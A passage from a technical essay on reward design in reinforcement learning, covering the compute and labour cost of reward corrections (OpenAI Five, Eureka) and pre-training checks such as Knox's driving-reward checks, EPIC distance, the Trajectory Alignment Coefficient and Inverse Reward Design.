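In total, the five agents in the best version of this experiment trained for 50 million steps, about a twentieth of the number used in the failed search with three requirements. The comparison slightly favours the method, because each of its agents trained for more than three times as long as an agent in the search, which may have helped. The total also leaves out Roy's preliminary experiments on how often to update the multipliers. Roy also tested the method on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and jump pads, where an agent met four requirements, but a single agent needed up to 50 million steps.

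A badly chosen requirement can still waste a run. Roy required one agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier on that requirement kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed, and the agent did not recover after Roy substituted a feasible requirement. Fixing the multipliers' total prevented the collapse. The designer still has to think of every requirement, as with a hand-written reward.

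### Why one revision takes many training runs

The cost model has a term $m$ for the number of policies trained in each round, which is rarely 1. Training involves chance, so designers repeat it with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the program's random choices. Suppose a good reward produces a competent policy in 70 per cent of runs, and a worse reward does so in 30 per cent. If the designer trains one policy on each, the good reward does better only 49 per cent of the time, and the two tie in most other cases. With five policies on each, the good reward does better 85 per cent of the time, but training takes five times as much compute.

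Designers who can't tell in advance which revision will work may also train policies on several candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka, a program that has a language model write rewards, on a task where a simulated robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. After a million training steps each, the policies trained on them had success rates from 0 to 89 per cent, so a designer who tried only one reward could have got either result. A full search in the same benchmark trains 40 policies for each seed.

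Testing eight candidates with five seeds in three environments takes 120 runs per round. In another part of the thesis, Roy and co-authors compared seven training methods on four tasks for teams of agents. For each method on each task, they tried 50 settings with three seeds, then retrained the best with ten. This took 4,480 runs and about three years of processor time. The settings included the weights of extra training objectives, which are much like the weights in a reward.

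Each run can still be cheap enough that labour costs more than computing. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automated search for a reward to improve a language model's reasoning. The search tested 50 rewards in five rounds. Each test took 40 to 50 minutes, and the whole search took about 40 hours on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a desktop GPU. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, the search would cost $40, less than half an hour of the designer's time in the cost model. This is one small experiment, and the $40 excludes the work of setting up the search.

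Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that repeating the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II at grandmaster level, would cost several million dollars. They also estimated that the standard benchmark of more than 50 Atari games, with five runs per game, takes over 1,000 GPU days. These are 2022 estimates for research systems, and newer hardware will have changed the prices. When runs are this expensive, the cost of a correction depends mainly on whether the designers have to retrain from scratch.

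### The price of starting again

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) contains an unusually clear measurement of the labour and compute that correction takes. It describes OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2 by controlling a team of five heroes trying to destroy the other team's base. OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and beat the world champions shortly before training ended.

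The team changed the system about every two weeks during those ten months. It gave the agents new information and new actions, enlarged the network, and kept up with new versions of the game. Changing the shape of a network's inputs or layers normally means training a new network, but the team carried the old weights across using a set of methods it called surgery.

In the simplest case, surgery leaves the policy's behaviour exactly as it was. Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx$, and the designers add new observations $x_{\text{new}}$ to its input. They give the new inputs weights of zero:

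$$\hat{y} = \begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The output stays the same at first, and further training moves the zeros to more useful values. Changes to the game itself can't preserve behaviour exactly, so where possible the team phased them in by gradually raising the share of training games that included them. When the team added one new action without phasing it in, the agents used it badly, adapted their whole strategy to games full of that mistake, and lost a lot of skill.

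To find out how much compute surgery had saved, Berner and colleagues trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at $10^{15}$ calculations per second.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for optimisation (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Calendar time | 10 months | 2 months |
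| Major surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98 per cent of games against OpenAI Five |

If the team had restarted after each of 20 surgeries and trained for two months every time, the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10 and used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, four times the compute it actually used. Berner and colleagues call their version of this estimate naive, since a team facing such delays would have made fewer changes. Surgery also allowed changes that would have been impossible without it, whatever the budget. For example, the team moved to a new version of the game eight days before the match with the champions, when a restart would have taken two months.

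Rerun used a fifth of the computing that OpenAI Five did, but it relied on code and settings that the team had worked out during the longer run. Still, OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached, so carrying the old weights through so many changes may have done lasting harm to its performance.

The computing figures also understate the cost, because they cover only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the spending. Most of the rest went on playing the training games. Berner and colleagues advise taking the total for OpenAI Five "with a large grain of salt", because it leaves out everything before they last chose to start over. The published list of surgeries omits the many that failed, and nobody has published the team's hours.

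Few of the changes concerned the reward. The team wrote it once at the start, using its knowledge of the game, and adjusted it slightly when new versions came out. It gave 5 for winning, 0.006 for each unit of gold and −1 for a hero's death, along with about 20 other terms. The published list of surgeries contains no reward changes because it omits minor edits such as better reward weights. OpenAI Five is therefore good evidence of how much labour and compute a restart takes, but not of how many restarts a faulty reward would cause.

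Berner and colleagues describe one correction in detail. At some stage the five heroes began moving together in one lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fighting whoever came. This worked well in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The team began assigning heroes to lanes at random and deducted 0.15 points for each second a hero spent in the wrong one. A later comparison of training with and without the assignments showed little benefit, so the correction may have been unnecessary. At this scale, it is impractical to check every diagnosis by training a second full system.

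The team also changed how the heroes shared their rewards. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar{\rho}$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

where $\tau$ is called team spirit. The designers wanted $\tau = 1$, which makes every hero care only about the team. But agents learned basic skills faster when their own actions had more effect on their reward, so the team began with 0.3 and raised it as training went on. Designers can plan a change like this in advance and make it gradually within a single run, which costs far less than discovering the need for it afterwards.

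A small experiment used hardly any reward engineering, rewarding agents only for winning or losing. They learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written program consistently. In some tasks, then, a team can use more computing time instead of designing a shaped reward. Nobody has trained the win-or-lose version to a champion's level, so we don't know how much more computing time that would take.

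### Reusing data after the reward changes

A designer who revises a reward may be able to keep two products of the earlier training, the recorded experience and the network's weights.

Recorded experience usually consists of steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The designer can recalculate the reward on every step with the new reward function, provided that the record contains whatever the function needs. Roy's program stores the main reward and a separate 0 or 1 for each requirement, which makes recalculation easy. Suppose the agent gained 0.2 for progress on one step but looked away from the marker. With a penalty of 0.1, its reward is 0.1. If the designer later raises the penalty to 0.25, the program can recalculate the reward as −0.05 without running the simulation again. If the designer instead decides to penalise the force of the robot's grip, and nobody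 recorded the force, the new reward can't be calculated from the old data.

The same bookkeeping lets a designer score an old policy under new weights, because returns are linear in the rewards:

$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k w_k^{\text{new}} J_{C_k}(\pi)$$

Roy's program keeps a separate estimate of each term on the right side of the formula. The formula gives the return of the designer's existing policy. It doesn't identify the policy that training would find under the new reward, which is usually what the designer wants to know.

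Whether relabelled data can speed up the next round depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and related algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose. Roy's agents drew on a store of up to a million past steps. PPO, which trained OpenAI Five, needs data from a policy very close to the current one. Berner and colleagues found that training slowed significantly when the data lagged eight versions behind, which was a few minutes in their system, and that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Such a system could not usefully train on games from a month earlier, even if their rewards were relabelled perfectly.

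Data collected under an old reward also contain mostly the behaviour that reward encouraged. If the designers of the CoastRunners agent had relabelled its recorded runs with a reward for finishing, circling would have earned little reward. But few of those runs would have shown a boat completing the course, so the agent could have learned to avoid circling without learning how to finish.

### When the old behaviour survives

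Starting from the old weights can save far more than reusing data. Agarwal and colleagues took an agent that had trained on Atari games for 200 million frames, changed the rule for updating its network and continued training. After another 20 million frames, it matched an agent trained from scratch with the new rule for 400 million. The reward stayed the same in their experiments, so most of what the agent knew was still correct, whereas a designer corrects a reward to get rid of something the agent has learned.

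The amount of retraining a correction requires depends largely on whether it lowers the reward for the old behaviour. Suppose the boat can leave the lagoon only by making five particular turns in a row, and the trained policy makes each with probability 0.01. It then leaves about once in ten billion attempts, whereas an untrained policy that chooses between two turns at random leaves about once in 32. If the designer adds a bonus for finishing, the untrained boat will soon find it, but the trained boat may keep circling and never reach it. If the designer instead removes the reward for repeated hits on the same target, the trained boat's reward drops on its next lap, which immediately gives training a signal to change the policy.

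OpenAI Five had a related problem with Roshan, a powerful creature that stays in one part of the map. Early in training, the agents had no chance against it, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they would have learned never to go near it. The team solved this by giving Roshan random health in each training game, so that even weak agents sometimes won. The reward didn't change in this case, but an agent that had good reason to avoid something under an old reward can likewise keep avoiding it after the reason is gone.

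Copying the old policy into a new network carries the same risk. Agarwal and colleagues wanted the new agent to learn from the old one without depending on it, so they gradually reduced the pressure to imitate during training and removed it after 6 million of 10 million frames. They found that methods that keep the new agent close to the old one can limit how much it improves. If the old agent had learned to exploit a faulty reward, such a method would tend to preserve the exploit.

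Despite these risks, designers often reuse weights when they revise a reward. The two methods that performed best in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* both start from a policy trained in an earlier round. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often reusing weights preserves a fault that training from scratch would have removed. A designer who suspects such a fault can train one policy from scratch on the revised reward and compare the two, or go back to a copy saved before the fault appeared.

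Leftovers from an abandoned reward can also be hard to notice. The Dota 2 team briefly chose the team spirit at random in each game and told the agents its value through 128 learned numbers. The team dropped the idea, but surgery could not easily remove parts of the network, so the numbers stayed. Somebody later set them all to zero while investigating another fault, and the altered system won about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered one. Berner and colleagues don't know why zero worked better, but they think training missed the improvement because the shaped reward was about the same either way.

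## Can a bad reward be caught before training?

Training policies is often the most expensive part of a round of correction, so a designer saves the most by finding a fault in the reward before training starts. At the previous section's hypothetical prices, one round across ten environments costs $450, while finding the same fault in 15 minutes with a calculator costs $25.

Checking the reward itself also avoids two mistakes that people make when they judge it by a trained policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that people can reject a good reward because the algorithm failed to optimise it, or accept a bad one because its faults don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, and nobody notices the fault until A becomes unavailable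 and the agent goes to C instead of B.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) drew up eight checks and applied them to the 19 driving papers described earlier. They examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. The number of papers varies by check because some lacked the necessary information.

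| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for outcomes | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Order of preference | The reward ranks two trips in the opposite order to nearly everybody | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way that the reward pays for | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
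| 5. Missing attributes | The reward has no term for something people care about | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward by watching agents learn | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

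In the journal version, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) treat failing any of the first five checks as a fault and failing any of the last three as a warning. In the earlier version, they treated missing attributes as only a warning. Checking for missing attributes relies heavily on judgement. Knox and colleagues assumed that a driving reward should cover progress, journey time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the outside world, and they judged that each of the ten rewards lacked at least one of these.

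Redundant attributes are easier to miss because each term looks sensible. If a reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it counts collision damage to the car twice. The designer can't simply drop either penalty, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

The fourth check normally needs a trained policy. The designer takes a trajectory (a record of one run) in which the agent misbehaved, edits out the misbehaviour and compares the two returns. But a designer who can imagine the misbehaviour can make the same comparison before training. In the invented boat-race figures, circling earned 400 points and finishing earned 200, so anyone who had thought of circling in the lagoon could have found the fault without training an agent.

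Comparing two imagined trips can also expose a fault in a single term. Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress as the share of the route the car completes. By that measure, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

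### A crash, a parked car and a successful trip

The second and third checks use three trips: one that arrives, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Almost everyone would rank them in the order arrive, stay parked, crash. If a policy crashes on a share $q$ of its trips and otherwise arrives, driving earns more on average than staying parked when

$$(1-q)\,G_{\text{arrive}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}} > G_{\text{parked}}$$

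where each $G$ is the return for that trip. Provided that a crash earns less than parking, this rearranges to

$$q < \frac{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

One of the ten papers, published by Isele and colleagues in 2018, trained a car to cross intersections. Its reward was −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so a successful one earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash after 10 steps earns $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit takes 100 steps and earns −1. Driving therefore earns more than waiting when

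$$q < \frac{0.8 + 1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.165$$

Under this reward, an agent that crashes on one crossing in seven does better by driving than by staying where it is.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Driving earns more than parking if the crash rate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues, intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | Below 16.5% |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | Below 3.8% |
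| CARLA, a city driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | Anything up to 100% |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, city driving | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | Anything up to 100% |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the appendix by Knox and colleagues prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their threshold matches the full penalty in the table.)

Only the first two of the nine rewards in the table ranked the crash below the parked car. CARLA's reward adds 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets the crash. The reward of Toromanoff and colleagues deducts 1 point for a crash, which the car can earn back in a tenth of a second at the right speed.

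Under these rewards, a car still has a reason to avoid collisions once it is moving, so it will not necessarily learn to crash on purpose. A collision ends the episode, and a car that crashes halfway along the CARLA route forfeits about 500 points. The fault would matter for an agent that drives badly and could refuse to drive, because these rewards never make refusing the better choice.

Knox and colleagues also compared the rewards with human drivers by converting each threshold into kilometres per collision. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive, would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that driver has. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two rewards in the table, whose routes are only 20 and 40 metres long and run through places where collisions are likely, though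 few people would accept a crash on one crossing in seven, whatever the distance. One of the other seven rewards came from a racing video game.

The calculation also gives the collision penalty that would fix the intersection reward. For a threshold of $q$, it is $1.8/q - 0.9$. To make the car wait unless it crashes less than once in 10,000 crossings, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about 18,000, a number few people would guess. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the designer can look up some of the weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

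A penalty of 18,000 could stop the car from learning. An untrained car crashes often, so it would correctly learn to stay still and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and propose starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves. OpenAI Five's designers similarly raised team spirit during training.

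The results depend on details that papers often leave out. For intersections where something blocks the view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. If nothing else changes, waiting then earns −3 and the threshold rises from 16.5 to 35 per cent, so a longer time limit makes a higher crash risk acceptable under the reward. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the papers' authors.

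The survey's calculations also required assumptions about some route lengths and speeds, and they ignored discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 applied at every step, the intersection threshold falls only to about 13 per cent. The survey is better evidence of the rewards published up to 2020 than of those companies use in cars on the road.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The driving checks compare a few trips. Gleave and colleagues developed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares two whole reward functions. Multiplying a reward by 10 or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the best policy, so EPIC removes these differences before comparing the rewards.

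It begins by replacing each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with a standard version:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \bar{R}(s') - \bar{R}(s) - \gamma \bar{R}$$

Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar{R}$ is the average of $\bar{R}(s)$ over random starting states, drawn from the same distribution. To see why shaping disappears, suppose somebody has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, and let $m$ be the average potential. The four terms of the formula then change by

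$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + \left[\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')\right] + \left[\Phi(s) - \gamma m\right] + \left[\gamma m - \gamma^2 m\right] = 0$$

EPIC then takes a sample of transitions (moves from one state to the next) and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. Correlation ignores scale, which deals with multiplication. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

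so it is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In one test, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a three-by-three grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, both rewards have the same best policy, so they would look equivalent to someone watching trained agents. If the agent sometimes slips, only one of the rewards makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. For a set of simple rewards in another environment, a rough version of the EPIC calculation took only 17 seconds.

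Another experiment tested whether a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicts the result of training. An agent had to move around a wall to reach a goal, and policies trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 produced policies that did almost as well. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced policies with returns of about −27 and −31.

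A faulty reward can still cause a large loss when its distance from the true reward is small, as the three-step example shows. The true reward is 5 for arriving, and the faulty one adds 1 for any move that ends nearer the goal. Suppose the four positions are equally likely in the averages, and the sample gives equal weight to six moves: three forward, two back, and staying at the goal for no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the distance is about 0.09, close to that of a learned reward that worked well. Yet the best policy under the faulty reward steps back and forth forever, and its true return is zero.

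This doesn't contradict the theory. Gleave and colleagues prove that the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward, and $K$ grows if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. In the three-step example this limit is above 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 4.90. With a discount factor near 1, the distance has to be extremely small before the theorem guarantees anything useful.

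EPIC requires a second reward for comparison, which is the main obstacle for a designer. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees, but methods that share training data may also share that data's errors. Comparing a revised reward with its predecessor may be more practical. If the distance is zero on a sample that covers every transition, the revision cannot have changed the best policy, and a designer who hoped to correct the agent's behaviour can skip training.

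### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

People who cannot write down the true reward can often say which of two runs they prefer. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the agreement score in the studies by Muslimani and colleagues, measures how well a reward matches such judgements. A person ranks some trajectories, the program ranks the same ones by return, and Kendall's tau-b measures the agreement:

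$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with the driving reward from the second section, which gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Their example also includes a risky policy that arrives 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise, for an average return of 4. A person would probably rank the four in the order arrive, stay parked, drive riskily, crash. The reward puts risky driving above staying parked but matches the person's order on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. The table extends their example to larger penalties.

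| Reward for a crash | Average return for risky driving | Pairs in the same order | Opposite order | Tied by the reward | Coefficient | Driving earns more than parking below a crash rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 16.7% |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 10% |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.1% |

The last reward gets a perfect score, even though it ranks driving above staying parked for a car that crashes on 9 per cent of its trips. The coefficient doesn't reflect this fault because the list contains only one risky policy. Adding a policy that crashes once in 1,000 trips would expose it, if that risk is high enough that the policy should rank below staying parked.

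Unlike EPIC, the coefficient needs no reference reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect it either, as long as all the trajectories start from the same state or distribution of states, because shaping then shifts their average returns by the same amount.

To test how many trajectories a person has to rank, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards for Hungry Thirsty using lists of different lengths and compared the results with those from a list of 1,200. The average correlation was 0.83 for lists of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. Other tasks may need longer lists. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applied the coefficient to a racing game and found that it reliably predicted preferences after training only when the set of judgements was large enough. The complete set contained 400 judgements, but the main experiments collected only 10 per round for at most four rounds,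 so the coefficient probably did not help much in them.

In the Hungry Thirsty study, each of the 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards without help, with the coefficient, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. Muslimani and colleagues report that the coefficient cut perceived workload by a factor of 1.5. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings show a slightly larger drop, from 3.19 without help to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot as well. Eighty-two per cent of participants found one of the versions with the coefficient most useful. As described earlier, correct choices rose from about 65 to 93 per cent, a relative increase of 41 per cent.

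Participants took about 11 minutes on average with the rewards alone, 5.6 minutes with the coefficient, and 6.6 minutes with both the coefficient and the plot. With so few participants, these differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which someone has to do before anyone can use the coefficient.

Several features of the study probably made the task easier than designing a reward. Participants chose between two finished rewards. The researchers told them that the ranking came from a domain expert, but had derived it from the task metric, so it contained no human errors. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for fewer than two steps per episode, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the coefficient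 separates two fairly good rewards.

The Lunar Lander study is closer to real design because participants chose the weights themselves. Those who saw the coefficient reported about 30 per cent less workload and made about 44 adjustments each, none of which required a training run. At a hypothetical price of $5 per policy, training even one policy per adjustment would have cost about $220 per participant.

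### Behaviour that nobody thought to list

All these checks examine behaviour that somebody has chosen or sampled. Training searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which the checks may not have covered.

The boat race shows how much one missing trajectory can matter. With the 300-point bonus and no discounting, going straight to the finish earned 500 and circling forever earned 400. A designer who ranked only those two trajectories would get a coefficient of 1. Circling six times and then finishing earned 680, more than either. A person would probably rank this trajectory between the other two, so adding it lowers the coefficient to $(2-1)/3 = 0.33$.

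Gleave and colleagues built a reward to test the same weakness in EPIC. Their Mirage reward matches the true reward for the agent navigating around the wall, except near a distant point on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. They measured its distance from the true reward using three samples of transitions.

| Source of the transitions | Mirage | Best learned reward |
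|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| An expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.026 |

Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the best learned reward, yet Mirage looks better on the first two samples. Neither sample includes many visits to the false goal, because the expert goes straight to the goal and random actions rarely get past the wall. The mixture includes many, because it often follows the expert around the wall and then wanders off.

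Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling widely among plausible transitions, which is sensible, but it is hard to check that a sample is wide enough. They could check because they knew where the false goal was and could tell that the mixture had reached it. They also note that watching a trained policy has the same limitation.

A larger sample can still easily miss a rare exploit. If one in 10,000 randomly generated trajectories contains the exploit, a sample of 12 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, and a sample of 1,200 has about an 11 per cent chance. But once a training algorithm comes across the exploit, it makes the exploit more likely on the next attempt.

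Muslimani and colleagues got more varied trajectories by taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards. These trajectories are more likely to include the strange behaviour that optimisation produces, but the check then requires some training. The designer can keep the ranked trajectories and score every later version of the reward on them without repeating that training. After each round of training on a reward, the designer can add any new exploit to the set. An old exploit then can't return unnoticed, but finding a new one may still take another round of training.

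## Can the reward be inferred from people instead of written by hand?

A designer who uses every check in the previous section still has to write each correction. Researchers have tried to automate some of that work with programs that infer what people want, either from the rewards they write or from their judgements of an agent's behaviour.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she never thinks about lava, and a robot that maximises her reward may drive through it. The paper proposes that the robot treat her reward as evidence about what she wants in the environments she had in mind, and stay uncertain about what she wants in others.

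This requires a model of how people write rewards. The model describes each trajectory by a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of steps on grass, and each reward by a list of weights $w$, so that a trajectory's return is $w^\top \phi$. A designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment $\tilde{M}$:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, {w^*}^{\top} \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

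Here $w^*$ is the true set of weights, $\tilde{w}$ is the set the designer writes, and $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature list of a robot that follows $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment. $\beta$ stands for the designer's skill. If it is zero, the designer picks rewards at random.

Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward once Alice has written hers:

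$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ beforehand. The normalising constant $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward that Alice could have written.

In an invented example, Alice's training map has two paths, one of six dirt squares and one of four grass squares. She gives −1 for dirt, −2 for grass and 0 for anything else, so the robot takes the dirt path. Suppose three candidates for the true reward are equally likely beforehand, $\beta$ is 1, and Alice could have written only two rewards, one leading to each path.

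| Possible true reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava | True return of dirt path | True return of grass path | Chance that Alice writes the dirt-path reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless | −1 | −2 | 0 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Lava is bad | −1 | −2 | −5 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Grass is as good as dirt | −1 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Alice's reward is good evidence that she dislikes grass. It is no evidence at all about lava, because the training map had none.

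On a new map, the robot can cross two dirt squares and one lava square, or go around over six dirt squares. Crossing earns −2 if lava is harmless and −7 if it is bad, which averages −4.3 over the three possibilities. Going around always earns −6. A robot that maximised the average would therefore still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the trajectory $\xi$ with the best worst case instead:

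$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\, w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The worst case is −7 for crossing and −6 for going around, so the robot goes around.

Adding the same amount to every outcome under one possible reward doesn't change the ranking of outcomes under that reward, but it can change which reward looks worst. This complicates worst-case planning but not averaging. The robot therefore needs a common reference point for comparing rewards, and in preliminary tests the average behaviour in the training environment worked best.

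The normalising constant is harder to compute. The example had only two rewards that Alice could have written, but normally there are infinitely many, and predicting the robot's behaviour under each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first samples a limited number of rewards. The second borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The program works out how the robot would behave under Alice's reward in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

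The experiments used random grid maps, with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava in testing, and measured in how many runs the robot touched lava. Inference with cautious planning reliably avoided the lava when the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, and also when it received only 50 raw sensor readings and had no lava feature. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

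No human designer took part in these experiments, and in the simpler ones the researchers drew the written rewards at random. The rewards were also linear in the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The method makes it less dangerous to leave something out of the written reward, but somebody still has to specify the reward for new terrain.

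### One reward per environment

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses the same inference to save the designer's time. The designer writes a separate reward $\tilde{\theta}_i$ for each of $N$ environments, and the program multiplies the evidence together:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde{\theta}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{\theta}_i \mid \theta, \tilde{M}_i)$$

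Averaging the weights would work less well. A designer tuning a reward for a map without lava may leave the lava weight at any value, and an average would include that arbitrary number. In the formula, a map without lava is equally consistent with every lava weight, so only the maps with lava affect the inferred lava weight.

In the first of two user studies, 30 people tuned rewards for five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people tuned four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and each used both methods. The researchers showed them the path to produce, which came from a hidden true reward. They then measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan, in environments the participants had not seen.

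On average across the studies, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. Participants in the grid study always used separate design first, so any benefit from practice would have gone to the other method.

The gains were smaller in three follow-up experiments, each with about 80 people and a wider range of grid worlds. Separate design took 25.7 per cent less time and produced 43.6 per cent less regret, but the advantage disappeared under some conditions.

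| What the researchers varied | Where separate design helped most | Where the advantage faded |
|---|---|---|
| Number of environments | 5 | No significant time saving with 3, 7 or 9 |
| Terrain types in each environment, out of 5 | 3 or 4 | About equal with 2 or 5 |
| Number of rewards that produce the right path in each environment | Many | With few, no significant reduction in regret |

The first row is surprising given the cost model in the section on labour and compute, where a reward that had to work everywhere at once became vastly more expensive as the number of environments grew. The saving from separate design should therefore have been largest with nine environments. But the grid worlds all used the same five terrain types, so a reward that works in five of them probably works in most of the others, whereas separate design needs another tuning session for each.

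Showing participants the right path also spared them from deciding what the robot should do, which a designer normally has to do before choosing weights that produce that behavior.

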